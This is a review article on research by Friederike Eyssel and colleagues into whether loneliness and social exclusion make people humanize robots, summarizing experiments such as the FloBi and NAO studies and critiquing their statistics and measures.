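# Friederike Eyssel on loneliness, social needs and the humanizing of robots

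## Why loneliness might make a robot seem human

Some psychologists hold that the need for company makes people who lack contact with others more likely to treat a robot as though it had feelings, intentions and a mind. This is called anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. People also anthropomorphize animals, cars and the weather, and the Greek philosopher Xenophanes described the habit in the sixth century BC. People anthropomorphize robots especially easily because many robots move on their own and have a face or a voice.

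Friederike Eyssel, a social psychologist at Bielefeld University, was one of the first researchers to study the anthropomorphism of robots with social psychology's experimental methods. She writes on her staff page (*Prof.'in Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*, Bielefeld University) that a postdoctoral link to a graduate school on "group-focused enmity" drew her to the study of dehumanization, the denial of essentially human traits to other people. At the same time, she wanted to know why people attribute such traits to things. She has been professor of applied social psychology and gender research at Bielefeld since 2015. In *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, Eyssel and Reich (2013) tested a prediction that three other psychologists had made six years earlier, and reported that people humanized a robot more after recalling a lonely episode.

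### The three-factor theory

People anthropomorphize only some things, and only some of the time. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) set out to explain when people do so. They proposed one cognitive influence and two motives, each of which leads to a different prediction about robots.

The cognitive influence is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge about humans that comes to mind when someone meets an unfamiliar thing. People know far more about being human than about being a robot, so they start from their knowledge of humans. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015) write in *Anthropomorphism* that people keep using human explanations until they have formed an adequate mental model of the other thing. So a robot should seem more human when its features remind people of humans, and less human once people understand how it works. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking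 at me*, Epley gives eyes and a voice as examples of such features.

In *Activating elicited agent knowledge*, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues (2012) gave a robot a male or female voice that sounded either humanlike or robotic. The voice changed how people judged the robot, most clearly once the researchers took the participants' own gender into account, so even the effect of a design feature like voice depends partly on the listener.

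Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict another agent's behavior so as to deal with it effectively. If a robot backs away when someone approaches, an observer could conclude that it is frightened. Phillips and de Visser (2026) point out in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* that the observer could also conclude that it is politely making room. Both readings make a puzzling movement understandable by giving the robot something human, either an emotion or manners. People should therefore anthropomorphize a robot more when they cannot tell what it will do next and have a reason to care.

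In *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior on perceptions*, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011) varied whether participants anticipated an interaction with a robot and whether the robot's behaviour was easy or hard to predict. Anticipating an interaction with an unpredictable robot led people to see it as more human. It also led them to accept the robot more, though one might expect people to prefer a machine they can predict. In a talk of the same year, *Expecting to meet a robot*, the three researchers linked such judgments to effectance motivation. A lonely person who expects to meet a robot therefore has two motives for seeing a mind in it, the need for company and effectance motivation, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of loneliness has to keep the expectation the same for everyone.

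Sociality motivation is the wish for social contact and affiliation. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo predict that people anthropomorphize more when they lack a sense of connection to other humans, and less when they feel well connected. If two people watched the same robot do the same thing, the lonelier one should see it as more like a person. Engineers cannot build this factor into a robot because it lies entirely in the observer.

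Zlotowski and colleagues considered the theory a success in research on robots. Eyssel has been more reserved. Wullenkord, Lacroix and Eyssel (2024) later reviewed the established models of anthropomorphism in a chapter of *Anthropomorphism and Human–Robot Interaction*, and the chapter's summary mentions the models' "empirical support (or lack thereof)".

### From an unmet need to an accepted robot

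In *Germ-Free Robotic Friends*, Penner and Eyssel (2022) draw on several older theories to explain why wanting company might lead people to believe that a machine has a mind. They start with the need to belong, the human drive to form and keep lasting relationships. When something frustrates this need, people feel lonely, and some become anxious or depressed.

The Belonging Regulation Model is a theory of how people respond to such a threat. According to the model, loneliness or rejection makes people monitor social cues more closely, such as the mood of the person they are talking to, because these cues help them behave in ways that others will accept. They also look for new chances to connect. Penner and Eyssel cite research in which social exclusion made people keener to bond with strangers, and other work in which lonely people turned to social media.

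A humanoid robot may turn its head, raise a hand or answer a question. On this account, a lonely person looks for such cues and takes them as signs of a mind, which makes the robot a possible partner. The last step is acceptance, in which the person looks forward to talking with the robot, wants the conversation to last, and may be willing to tell it personal things. Penner and Eyssel were particularly interested in this self-disclosure because, among humans, it goes together with liking and closeness.

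Eyssel and Reich described humanizing pets, gods and other nonhuman things as an alternative strategy that people might use if their need for affiliation is unmet and no social partners are available. So a lonely person who can call a friend would have less reason to turn to a robot.

The chain is plausible, but evidence for one link does not establish the others. Even if lonely people credit a robot with more of a mind, their closer attention to social cues may not be the cause. The motive is also hard to observe. In the abstract of *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (*Psychological Science*), Bartz and colleagues note earlier findings that lonely people attribute traits such as free will to things such as alarm clocks, "presumably" to meet an unmet need. The caution is warranted because a correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism does not by itself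 show what people are trying to achieve.

Seeing a mind in a robot and accepting it do not always go together. In the textbook *Human–Robot Interaction*, Bartneck, Belpaeme, Eyssel and colleagues (2024) link anthropomorphism to trust and liking, but also to threat, because some people feel that a humanlike machine encroaches on what makes them human. Others are disappointed when a robot with a face and arms cannot do what its appearance led them to expect. People can also accept a robot without seeing any mind in it. Much of the research on robot acceptance has relied on the technology acceptance model, which explains people's willingness to use a machine by how useful and easy to use it seems, and so treats the robot as a tool. Wanting a robot as company is a different kind of acceptance, and a questionnaire about usefulness would miss it. It is also uncertain whether anthropomorphism comes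 before acceptance, because Zlotowski and colleagues report evidence that merely interacting with a robot can increase anthropomorphism.

People often add to this chain of reasoning that contact with the robot then satisfies the need to belong. That claim requires separate evidence, because someone may welcome a robot eagerly and be just as lonely a month later.

### How researchers measure anthropomorphism

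In most studies in this field, participants see or meet a robot and then rate how far various statements apply to it. Two sets of scales are common, each from a different branch of psychology.

The first set measures mind perception, or how much of a mind people think something has. Earlier research had found that people judge minds, human and nonhuman, along two dimensions. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, communicate and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, pleasure or fear. Penner and Eyssel used seven-point scales to ask about NAO, a small humanoid robot. One agency item was "I think the robot NAO can make plans and work towards a goal", and one experience item was "I think the robot NAO can be afraid or fearful". The experience items formed the more consistent scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of .82, compared with .69 for agency. Cronbach's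 alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together, and its maximum is 1.

The second set comes from the study of dehumanization, the subject that first interested Eyssel. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two senses of being human. Uniquely human traits separate people from animals and mainly involve higher thought and morality. Human nature traits, such as warmth and basic emotions, are typical of people and separate them from machines, even if animals share some of them. Denying people uniquely human traits likens them to animals, while denying them human nature traits likens them to machines. Researchers studying robots reverse the procedure and ask which of these traits people are willing to attribute to a robot.

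Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck, in *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism*, used ten traits of each kind:

| Dimension | Favourable traits | Unfavourable traits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human | broadminded, humble, organized, polite, thorough | cold, conservative, hard-hearted, rude, shallow |
| Human nature | curious, friendly, fun-loving, sociable, trusting | aggressive, distractible, impatient, jealous, nervous |

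A typical item from the uniquely human list reads "The NAO is ... shallow", which participants rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The items for human nature, such as "nervous", take the same form. Half of the traits are unflattering, so participants will not automatically give the robot a high score for humanness just because they like it.

Złotowski and colleagues match agency with the uniquely human traits and experience with human nature. Phillips and de Visser, however, list "agency" among the traits of human nature, in line with a different use of the word in the dehumanization literature. Because the same label can mean different things, anyone comparing two studies has to look at the items themselves.

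It is less clear whether the two dimensions behave differently in practice. In the experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, participants quizzed a NAO robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot answered either correctly or wrongly. When told whether it was right, it reacted either with feeling (a "Yippee" and raised hands, or a lowered head) or with a flat "OK". Emotional reactions made the robot seem more humanlike, but correct answers did not. The researchers found only "some evidence" for more than one dimension, and stronger evidence was unlikely with 35 participants spread over four conditions. Still, the result suggests that loneliness should raise ratings of experience at least as much as ratings of agency, since a person who wants company presumably wants a companion that can feel.

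Zlotowski and colleagues compare all of these ratings with the way people talk about fiction. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street means that he does in the stories, without saying so. A participant who agrees that a robot can be afraid may likewise mean that it would be afraid if it were a person. Lonely people might score higher because they believe more or because they are more willing to pretend, and the ratings cannot show which.

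Phillips and de Visser use "humanlikeness" for the design of a robot and "anthropomorphism" for what people attribute to it. They note that one popular questionnaire, the Godspeed series, mixes the two in its anthropomorphism items. They also separate a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize from the response to one particular robot. A standard question about the general tendency is to what extent a tree has a mind of its own. To test whether loneliness changes how people perceive a robot, researchers need to show every participant the same robot and collect ratings of it.

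### Kinds of loneliness

Situational and chronic loneliness may have opposite effects. Situational loneliness comes from circumstances such as a divorce, a move to a new city or a lockdown. Chronic loneliness is a lasting sense that one's relationships fall short, and Penner and Eyssel trace it to personal vulnerabilities, including poor social skills.

Social exclusion occurs when other people ignore, avoid or reject someone. It can cause loneliness, but people can also be lonely without being excluded. In everyday life, people sometimes provoke exclusion by acting selfishly or inappropriately, but in an experiment the researcher decides who experiences it, whatever the participants are like. This makes exclusion much easier to study than long-term loneliness.

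Penner and Eyssel give a reason to expect chronically lonely people to withdraw where situationally lonely people reach out. People who have recently become lonely try to reconnect, for instance by seeking physical closeness. Excluded people behave similarly. Chronically lonely people often hold a negative view of others and expect rejection. A person who expects a cold reception may act guarded and so receive one. After enough such encounters, the person sees new contact as a risk of being hurt. If the same habits carry over to machines, a chronically lonely person should respond less warmly to a robot than someone who has recently become lonely.

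They may not carry over. Penner and Eyssel note that robots are less demanding, more predictable and less judgmental than people. Someone who avoids others for fear of rejection might therefore find a robot easier to approach. The three-factor theory does not settle the question, because both groups lack connection to other humans.

The distinction matters when testing the theory. Penner and Eyssel measured loneliness with questions such as "how often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Someone two weeks into a quarantine and someone who has felt alone for twenty years could both answer "often". If one sees a robot as more human and the other sees it as less human, their responses may cancel out, and a study with a single loneliness score would find no effect. For this reason Penner and Eyssel asked the questions twice, once about the present and once about the time before the pandemic.

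## Experiments that make people feel lonely or excluded

To test whether loneliness causes anthropomorphism, researchers have to make some people feel lonelier than others. Epley, Akalis and colleagues did this in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008), published a year after the three-factor theory. They ran one correlational study and two experiments, none of which involved a robot.

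### Gadgets, gods and pets

In the first study, 20 people completed an online survey about four gadgets. According to the Chicago Maroon, they judged whether the gadgets had five human qualities: a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. They also answered questions about their loneliness, and the lonelier participants gave the gadgets higher ratings. In a sample of 20, a correlation has to exceed about .44 to be statistically significant, so a study that small can detect only a strong relationship and tends to overestimate its strength.

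In the second study, the researchers used a false prediction to make some students feel lonely. They gave 99 University of Chicago students a personality questionnaire and said the answers would reveal their future. As the blog Effortless Incitement (2009) explains, they also told the students their real extraversion scores to make the prediction more credible. They then told half of the students that they would end up alone, and the other half that they would have rewarding relationships. Afterwards, the students rated their belief in supernatural things such as ghosts, miracles and God. Those who expected a lonely future reported stronger belief, but only if they had already believed in God.

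A prediction of lifelong solitude is upsetting, so a bad mood could have produced this result. The third study therefore added a group that was made to feel afraid. Harvard students watched a film clip and tried to empathize with the main character. According to Live Science's *Loneliness Breeds Belief in Supernatural*, the isolation group watched *Cast Away*, the fear group watched *The Silence of the Lambs*, and the control group watched the baseball comedy *Major League*. The students then picked three traits from a list of 14 to describe a pet they knew. Those in the isolation group were more likely than the others to choose traits such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic", and they also reported stronger supernatural belief. The frightened students instead saw more faces in a set of ambiguous figures.

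The paper concludes that lonely people "can make themselves a mindful gadget, a thoughtful pet, or a god", as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Solitude conjures imaginary companions* (2010). Both experiments covered gods and one also covered pets, but the claim about gadgets rested entirely on the correlation among 20 people.

That correlation has not held up well. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues surveyed 885 people in the United States about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found weak or no support for a link with chronic loneliness (*Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, 2024). They did not repeat the false predictions or the film clips, so their study did not test the experimental results. However, Chambers notes that later studies produced mixed results, particularly when researchers tried to induce loneliness (*Weak-to-no evidence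 for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, 2024).

Poor measurement may partly explain the failure. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, Xiao and his co-authors acknowledge "floor responses", meaning that many ratings were at the bottom of the scale. If nearly everyone denies that an alarm clock has feelings, there is little variation for loneliness to explain. Their measures of anthropomorphism were also only weakly related to one another. They had kept the gadgets from 2008 and accept that the dated technology might have contributed to the failure.

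### Reminders of someone close

In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) instead tested whether feeling connected reduces anthropomorphism.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes an online experiment with 178 people. Some participants thought of someone important to them whom they could trust. They listed six of the person's traits, imagined being together, and wrote a few sentences about their thoughts and feelings. The others did the same for an acquaintance. Everyone then read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand, and rated them.

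Lonelier people again anthropomorphized the gadgets more, in a sample almost nine times the size of the original. Participants who had written about someone close anthropomorphized the gadgets less than those who had written about an acquaintance. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation with loneliness, because the researchers decided which kind of person each participant wrote about. But every participant wrote about a person, so it is hard to tell whether thinking of someone close lowered the ratings or thinking of an acquaintance raised them.

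Attachment anxiety, an intense desire for closeness combined with a fear of abandonment, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. This fits the idea that people anthropomorphize because they want closeness, since anxiously attached people want it by definition, while some lonely people have given up on it.

In *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, Powers and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in how people see faces. They blended photographs of human faces with dolls' faces in varying proportions and asked students which ones were alive. Students with a stronger desire for social connection needed fewer human features before they called a face alive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Faces Are More Likely to Seem Alive* reports that the researchers then manipulated feelings of connection in a second group of students to test for a causal link.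 Those who felt disconnected also needed fewer human features. A doll-like face is closer to a humanoid robot than an alarm clock is, but judging that a face looks alive is simpler than judging that a machine can plan or feel fear.

### A lonely memory and the robot FloBi

Eyssel and Reich extended this work to robots in a two-page paper for the 2013 ACM/IEEE International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction in Tokyo. They asked one group of participants to recall an episode of loneliness or social exclusion, and a control group to recall what they had done the day before. Both groups then judged FloBi, a robot head with a cartoonlike face that engineers at Bielefeld had built.

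The lonely group humanized FloBi more, apparently because they had recalled a single episode of loneliness. They attributed more mental capacities to the robot, and more of the personality traits that people consider essentially human, according to Penner and Eyssel's later summary in *Germ-Free Robotic Friends*.

Comparing a memory of rejection with a neutral day leaves two other explanations open. Any unpleasant memory might have had the same effect, and the experiment had no equivalent of the frightened group from 2008 to test this. A memory of rejection also involves other people, so it might have made FloBi seem more human simply by bringing knowledge about humans to mind, which is the cognitive influence in the three-factor theory. Adding a group that recalls a happy social occasion could test the second explanation, because that memory also brings people to mind but should reduce loneliness.

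### The experiment during the first lockdown

Penner and Eyssel added such a group when they returned to the question in the spring of 2020. They had planned a laboratory experiment but ran it online because of the pandemic. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses, sample size and exclusion criteria in advance. They calculated that 129 participants would give them a 95% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

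Participants believed they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, the exclusion group wrote about a time when others had excluded them, the inclusion group wrote about a pleasant time with someone close, and the control group wrote about the previous day. In the second, all participants saw a picture and a short description of NAO and imagined having a conversation with it. They rated its warmth, agency and experience, how intimate they wanted the conversation to be, and how willing they were to discuss 16 topics, such as the music they liked.

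The researchers excluded 112 of 250 people, a large loss, and kept 138, in three groups that remained similar in size (43, 47 and 48). *Loneliness enhances the willingness to engage in interactions with robots*, an earlier conference abstract by Penner and Eyssel (2021), reports the same lack of an effect in a slightly larger sample of 143, so the result does not seem to depend on a few borderline exclusions.

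The writing task clearly affected how excluded people felt. On a seven-point scale, feelings of exclusion averaged 4.98 in the exclusion group, 2.68 in the control group and 1.66 in the inclusion group. The F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was 119.88, with 2 and 135 degrees of freedom. It tends to be around 1 when a manipulation has no effect.

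The participants' responses to NAO hardly differed:

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Exclusion | Inclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to self-disclose | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.73 |
| Preferred intimacy of conversation | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.69 |
| Warmth | 4.86 | 4.79 | 4.75 |
| Agency | 4.14 | 4.40 | 4.26 |
| Experience | 2.38 | 2.59 | 2.36 |

Exclusion had no detectable effect on the five outcomes, either together (F(10, 262) = 0.52, p = .874) or separately. If exclusion made no difference, chance would produce group differences at least as large as those in the joint test about 87% of the time. Contrary to the prediction, the excluded participants gave NAO the lowest ratings for agency.

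A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the exclusion and control groups of about −0.58 to +0.34 points for agency and −0.43 to +0.47 for experience. The data therefore count against any increase of more than about half a point on the seven-point scale, but a small increase remains possible. Ratings for experience were also low in every group, as most participants did not think that NAO could feel much. This suggests the same floor problem that Xiao and his co-authors had with gadgets.

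The inclusion group's results are also a problem for the theory. Its members had thought about someone close, much as Bartz's participants had, and they felt less excluded than the control group, so they should have humanized NAO least. But they gave it the highest average ratings for both agency and experience, though chance could easily explain the differences.

### Loneliness that the pandemic brought on

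Penner and Eyssel also measured how lonely participants already felt before the experiment. On a scale from 1 to 4, average loneliness had risen from 2.15 before social distancing to 2.54 at the time of the study. Just over half of the participants said they had become lonelier, while about 14% had become less lonely. The researchers defined situational loneliness as the current score minus the earlier one, and used the earlier score as an approximate measure of chronic loneliness.

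They then calculated how these scores correlated with the responses to NAO. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Asterisks mark the correlations that were significant at the usual 5% level:

| Response to NAO | Situational loneliness | Loneliness before the pandemic | Loneliness during the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | .22* | −.04 | .19* |
| Experience | .09 | −.03 | .06 |
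| Warmth | .16 | −.20* | −.02 |
| Willingness to self-disclose | .18* | −.11 | .08 |
| Looking forward to a conversation | .28* | −.13 | .17 |
| Wanting a long conversation | .23* | −.22* | .04 |

People whose loneliness had increased were more willing to talk to NAO and looked forward to it more. Their willingness to discuss topics low in intimacy correlated at .25 with situational loneliness, but the correlation was not significant for highly intimate topics. They also attributed more agency to NAO but not more experience, which is surprising if they wanted a companion.

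By contrast, participants who remembered being lonely before the pandemic tended to see less warmth in NAO and to want a shorter conversation. Yet independent raters judged the topics these participants proposed to be more intimate (r = .22). Penner and Eyssel suggest that lonely people may have thought of more negative subjects, which people generally regard as intimate.

All of these relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Situational loneliness and agency correlate at .22, so they share about 5% of their variance. The rest reflects other things, including measurement error. The share is about 8% for the strongest correlation, which involves looking forward to a conversation.

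Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. The researchers correlated four measures (the three loneliness scores and the feeling of exclusion after the writing task) with 14 responses to NAO, which makes 56 tests. At the 5% level, about three of these would be significant even if none of the measures were related to the responses. Eleven were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could explain several of the individual results. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Even counting only the 14 tests of situational loneliness, the threshold falls to about .0036. Looking forward to a conversation (p = .001) and talking about light topics (p = .003) meet this threshold, but agency (p = .009) and overall willingness to self-disclose (p = .032) do not. There is therefore weaker evidence that pandemic loneliness made people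 see more of a mind in NAO than that it made them want to talk.

The opposite signs come partly from how situational loneliness is calculated. It is current loneliness minus earlier loneliness, so anything that goes with low earlier loneliness will tend to go with a high difference score. For example, the wish for a long conversation had almost no correlation with loneliness during the study (.04), so its correlation with situational loneliness comes almost entirely from the score for the time before the pandemic. Agency is different because it did correlate with current loneliness.

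Participants gave that earlier score from memory, as Penner and Eyssel acknowledge. Someone having a miserable lockdown might remember the previous winter as more sociable than it was, which would inflate the difference score. Someone else might project present loneliness back onto the past. The researchers recommend measuring loneliness at two or more points instead. Even an accurate measure of change would leave the cause uncertain, because the pandemic did not make people lonely at random. Those who lost the most contact may already have been unusually sociable, and sociable people may be happier to chat with anyone, including a robot.

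### Why the exclusion memory had no effect

One of Penner and Eyssel's explanations for the null result is that participants never expected to meet NAO. Earlier research on exclusion had found that people do not try to connect with strangers they are unlikely to meet face to face. This could well explain why excluded participants were no keener to talk about themselves, but it is less convincing for the ratings of mind. Bartz's participants only read about gadgets online, and the students in 2008 were not expecting to meet a ghost, yet both studies reported effects. The explanation could account for the difference from the 2013 study only if participants in that study had expected to meet FloBi.

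Penner and Eyssel also suggest that recalling exclusion was too weak an experience. Other researchers use Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant, so that the exclusion happens during the experiment. But the 2020 writing task produced a very large difference in reported feelings, and it was adapted from the one that had apparently worked in 2013. If the task was too weak, the participants who felt most excluded should still have responded differently from the rest. Participants' feelings of exclusion had almost no correlation with agency (−.01), experience (−.02) or willingness to self-disclose (.04). Those who felt more excluded did want to talk to NAO for longer (.20), but that was the only significant correlation out of 14.

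The strong manipulation check leaves some doubt about whether participants still wanted company when they rated the robot, because its questions were about how they had felt during the recall task. Someone who has just described being left out of a party will report having felt left out, but may no longer feel much need for company a few minutes later. It would be better to ask participants, just before they rate the robot, how much they want to be with other people.

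Another possible explanation is that exclusion makes people avoid thinking about themselves. This applies to self-disclosure but would not affect how much warmth or mind they saw in NAO. Excluded people might prefer to ask a robot questions or play a game with it, but the study gave them no chance to do so.

The timing may have mattered more. The control group wrote about the previous day during a lockdown, when many days must have been lonely. If all the participants already lacked company, recalling one bad memory might have made them little lonelier. This would also help explain why the pandemic correlated with responses to NAO even though the writing task did not affect them. But in that case, the happy memories in the inclusion group should have made a noticeable difference, and they did not.

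The two robot experiments also used different robots and different instructions. The 2013 instructions mentioned loneliness or exclusion, while those in 2020 mentioned only exclusion, which is usually a single event and may leave people feeling hurt more than lonely. Penner and Eyssel recommend comparing the two kinds of memory directly and running a laboratory experiment in which people interact with the robot. The 2013 result may also have been a chance finding, or the true effect may be too small to detect reliably in a study of this size. One positive and one null result are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the second study was preregistered and had a strong manipulation check, so its null result is hard to dismiss.

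*Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to humanize robots. The researchers attributed this to a greater interest in robots as social partners. In the third study, according to PsyPost, they increased some participants' interest in socializing with robots, and those participants then attributed more human properties to the robots. The experiment manipulated interest rather than loneliness, so it does not directly contradict Eyssel and Reich, but it suggests that people can want a robot's company, and humanize it, without lacking human company.

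## Studies that measure how lonely people already are

Researchers can make people lonely for a few minutes with a writing task or a film clip. They can also ask people how lonely they already are and test whether lonelier people see a robot as more human. Loneliness measured this way is real and may have lasted for years.

Cause and effect are harder to separate in these studies. If lonelier people credit a robot with more feeling, loneliness may be the reason, but it is also possible that people who enjoy the company of machines see less of their friends, or that a third trait, such as attachment anxiety, produces both. Some participants also give high ratings on any scale, which can make two unrelated questionnaires correlate. Asking about loneliness before people meet the robot prevents the meeting from changing their answers, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

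### An industrial robot behind a pane of glass

In *Lonely Minds and Robotic Bonds*, Leichtmann, Gollob and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 558 people in total. Their robot was an industrial arm in Contact, an art installation by two members of the team, the artist Emanuel Gollob and the organizational psychologist Magdalena May. According to the art space esc, the arm stands behind a window and watches people walking past. When someone stops, it follows their movements and pokes softly at the glass. If they put a palm on the pane, the arm nestles against the other side. Gollob and May suggest in *Contact* that people may feel an emotional connection long before this moment.

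In one study, people watched a video of the robot online, and loneliness had no significant effect. In the two field studies, lonelier people ascribed more social traits to the robot and were more likely to behave socially toward it.

Visitors' behavior toward the robot provides evidence that ratings cannot, because people may only be pretending when they rate a robot as sociable. But treating the robot as a social partner does not prove that the visitors saw a mind in it, since people also talk to their cars without believing that the cars can hear them.

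Physical presence could explain why only the field studies found an effect. If lonely people watch more closely for social cues, a robot arm that turns toward them offers many, while a video doesn't respond to them. But the field visitors both saw the robot in person and interacted with it, and either could have produced the effect. They had also chosen to approach an artwork, which may set them apart from people who sign up for an online study.

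The results of two studies also do not necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. In samples of 100, for example, a correlation of .20 is significant at the 5% level and a correlation of .19 is not. To isolate the effect of the robot's presence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to meet the robot or watch it on video, and then test whether loneliness matters more in one group.

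*How do Lonely, Young Adults Perceive Interactive Technologies With Varying Human-Likeness?* (Horstmann and Boußard, 2024) suggests that presence is not enough. In this laboratory study, 101 people aged 18 to 35 talked for about ten minutes with either a NAO robot or the voice assistant Alexa. An experimenter secretly controlled the machine from the next room. It asked about happy and sad experiences, always saying something about itself first. Participants then rated how sociable and competent it was.

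Loneliness did not significantly predict any of the ratings. People who were lonelier in general tended to find the machine less sociable (β = −.21, p = .057), while people who felt lonelier at that moment tended to find it slightly more sociable (β = .15, p = .138). With a single predictor, β is the same as a correlation. Participants reported little loneliness at the time, averaging 1.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they answered that question after the conversation, which may have cheered them up. Finding a machine sociable is also different from thinking that it has a mind, so the result does not directly contradict the field studies.

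### When lonelier people see less in a robot

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Does trait loneliness predict rejection of social robots?* Chronically lonely people attributed fewer uniquely human traits to a robot and were less accepting of it. Horstmann and Boußard list these traits as humble, broadminded and polite.

All three traits are flattering. A chronically lonely person who expects other people to be unkind may expect the same of a robot, and so rate it as less polite without seeing it as less human. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking for ratings of unflattering traits that are also uniquely human, such as "rude" and "cold". People who see the robot as less human should give it lower ratings on these traits too, whereas people who expect it to be unkind should give it higher ones.

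The lower acceptance fits the six studies in Yu and Fan's (2024) *Lonely human and dominant robot*, which found that lonelier people had less favorable attitudes toward the idea of a companion robot. The people designers most hope to help with such robots may therefore be less willing than others to accept them.

Dang and Liu (2023) compared the United States with China to look for a cultural difference. According to Ke's *Socially connected people are likelier to see robots as having human traits*, they concluded that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphize robots in the West but less likely to in East Asia.

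In *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism*, a paper from the same year, Dang and Liu reported the three Chinese studies in which connected people humanized robots more. These studies manipulated connection or interest instead of measuring loneliness. In the first, according to PsyPost, one group of adults thought about times when they had felt connected to others, another thought about times when they had felt disconnected, and a third served as a control. All 299 participants then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated how far the robot could think, feel pain or have free will.

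The connected group gave the highest ratings, even after the researchers controlled for good mood. The three-factor theory predicts the opposite. The disconnected group gave about the same ratings as the control group, much as Penner and Eyssel found with excluded participants. So the experiment does not show that feeling lonely makes Chinese adults humanize a robot less.

In the second study, with 200 adults, people who felt connected were more interested in interacting with robots, and people with more interest rated both a receptionist robot and a companion robot more highly. The third study manipulated interest by giving participants false feedback about how interested they were. A weakness of this method is that people who have just been told they are very interested in robots may guess which answers the researchers hope for. None of the three studies involved a real robot.

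Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, contrast two accounts that could apply here. On the compensation account, people with unmet social needs are the most open to an artificial companion. On the "rich get richer" account, people with a secure social life can risk trying an unusual kind of relationship. Banks and Li recruited people at places such as community fairs and a museum, and had them chat for 15 minutes with a character on Replika, a companion chatbot. Participants who had already attributed more agency to AI expected the chatbot to be a more inspiring companion, but only if they already had a strong sense of meaning in life. That favors "rich get richer", but it doesn't show which people are more likely to see a mind in AI in the first place.

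### Robot appearance and mixed feelings

The effect of loneliness may also depend on what the robot looks like. Jung and Hahn (2023), in *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts*, recruited 137 people through Korean universities and showed them a video of a machine-like, animal-like or human-like robot interacting with a person. Loneliness had no overall effect on anthropomorphism. But the lonelier participants were, the lower they rated the animal-like robot's capacity to feel relative to the human-like robot's (β = −.50 for the interaction).

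One possible reason is that lonely people miss other humans, and a robot animal is a poor substitute for them. But the interaction shows only that the two slopes differ, so lonelier people could have seen more feeling in the human-like robot, less in the animal-like one, or both. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the study had about 46 people per robot and comparing two slopes requires a larger sample than estimating one.

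Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Robocalypse?*, considered whether loneliness makes people less ambivalent about robots. They reasoned that lonely people might see a robot as more human and its company as more rewarding, and so disregard its drawbacks. In their study, 163 students at Bielefeld read about VIVA, a child-sized home robot with animated eyes and a mouth, and listed positive and negative thoughts about having it at home. The researchers calculated ambivalence from the number of positive thoughts (P) and negative thoughts (N):

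(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Someone with three positive and three negative thoughts scores 3, while someone with five positive and one negative scores −1. Students also rated how conflicted they felt about VIVA.

Loneliness had almost no correlation with the calculated score (.10) or with the feeling of conflict (.07). Both correlations were positive, although the prediction was negative, and the lower ends of their 95% confidence intervals were only about −.05 and −.09. If loneliness reduces ambivalence at all, the reduction is very small. The students' lists suggest why lonely people might remain torn. The lists included 92 comments about companionship, such as "Not feeling lonely", but also 33 about isolation, such as "Neglecting social contacts".

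Lonelier students had more affective trust in VIVA, meaning they thought it more benevolent and caring (r = .28). They did not have more cognitive trust, the belief that it was competent and reliable (r = −.09). The article's discussion swaps the two labels, but the definitions and results are clear. Stapels and Eyssel suggest that lonelier students may have humanized VIVA and therefore thought it kinder, but they did not measure anthropomorphism, so they could not test this.

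Loneliness and affective trust may be more strongly related than the measured correlation, because measurement error weakens correlations. Cronbach's alpha was .72 for the loneliness scale and .67 for the affective trust scale. Correcting for this error, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, gives an estimate of about .40. The researchers urge caution about the trust result because they had no hypothesis about trust and were exploring many correlations.

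### Why the results disagree

Chance could account for some of the disagreement, because a handful of small studies can easily find correlations in opposite directions. Horstmann and Boußard had complete data on general loneliness for 87 people. Even if loneliness were unrelated to the ratings, about 95% of samples of that size would produce correlations between −.21 and +.21.

A more interesting explanation is that situational and chronic loneliness may have different effects. In another 2020 paper, Li, Yu and Peng found that people prompted to feel lonely judged a robot warmer and friendlier, the reverse of the pattern for chronic loneliness. Penner and Eyssel's pandemic correlations differ between the two kinds of loneliness in the same way. But researchers usually induce situational loneliness and measure chronic loneliness, so comparing studies cannot show whether the kind of loneliness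 or the method explains the difference. Studies that measure both kinds in the same people avoid this problem, but their results so far are weak.

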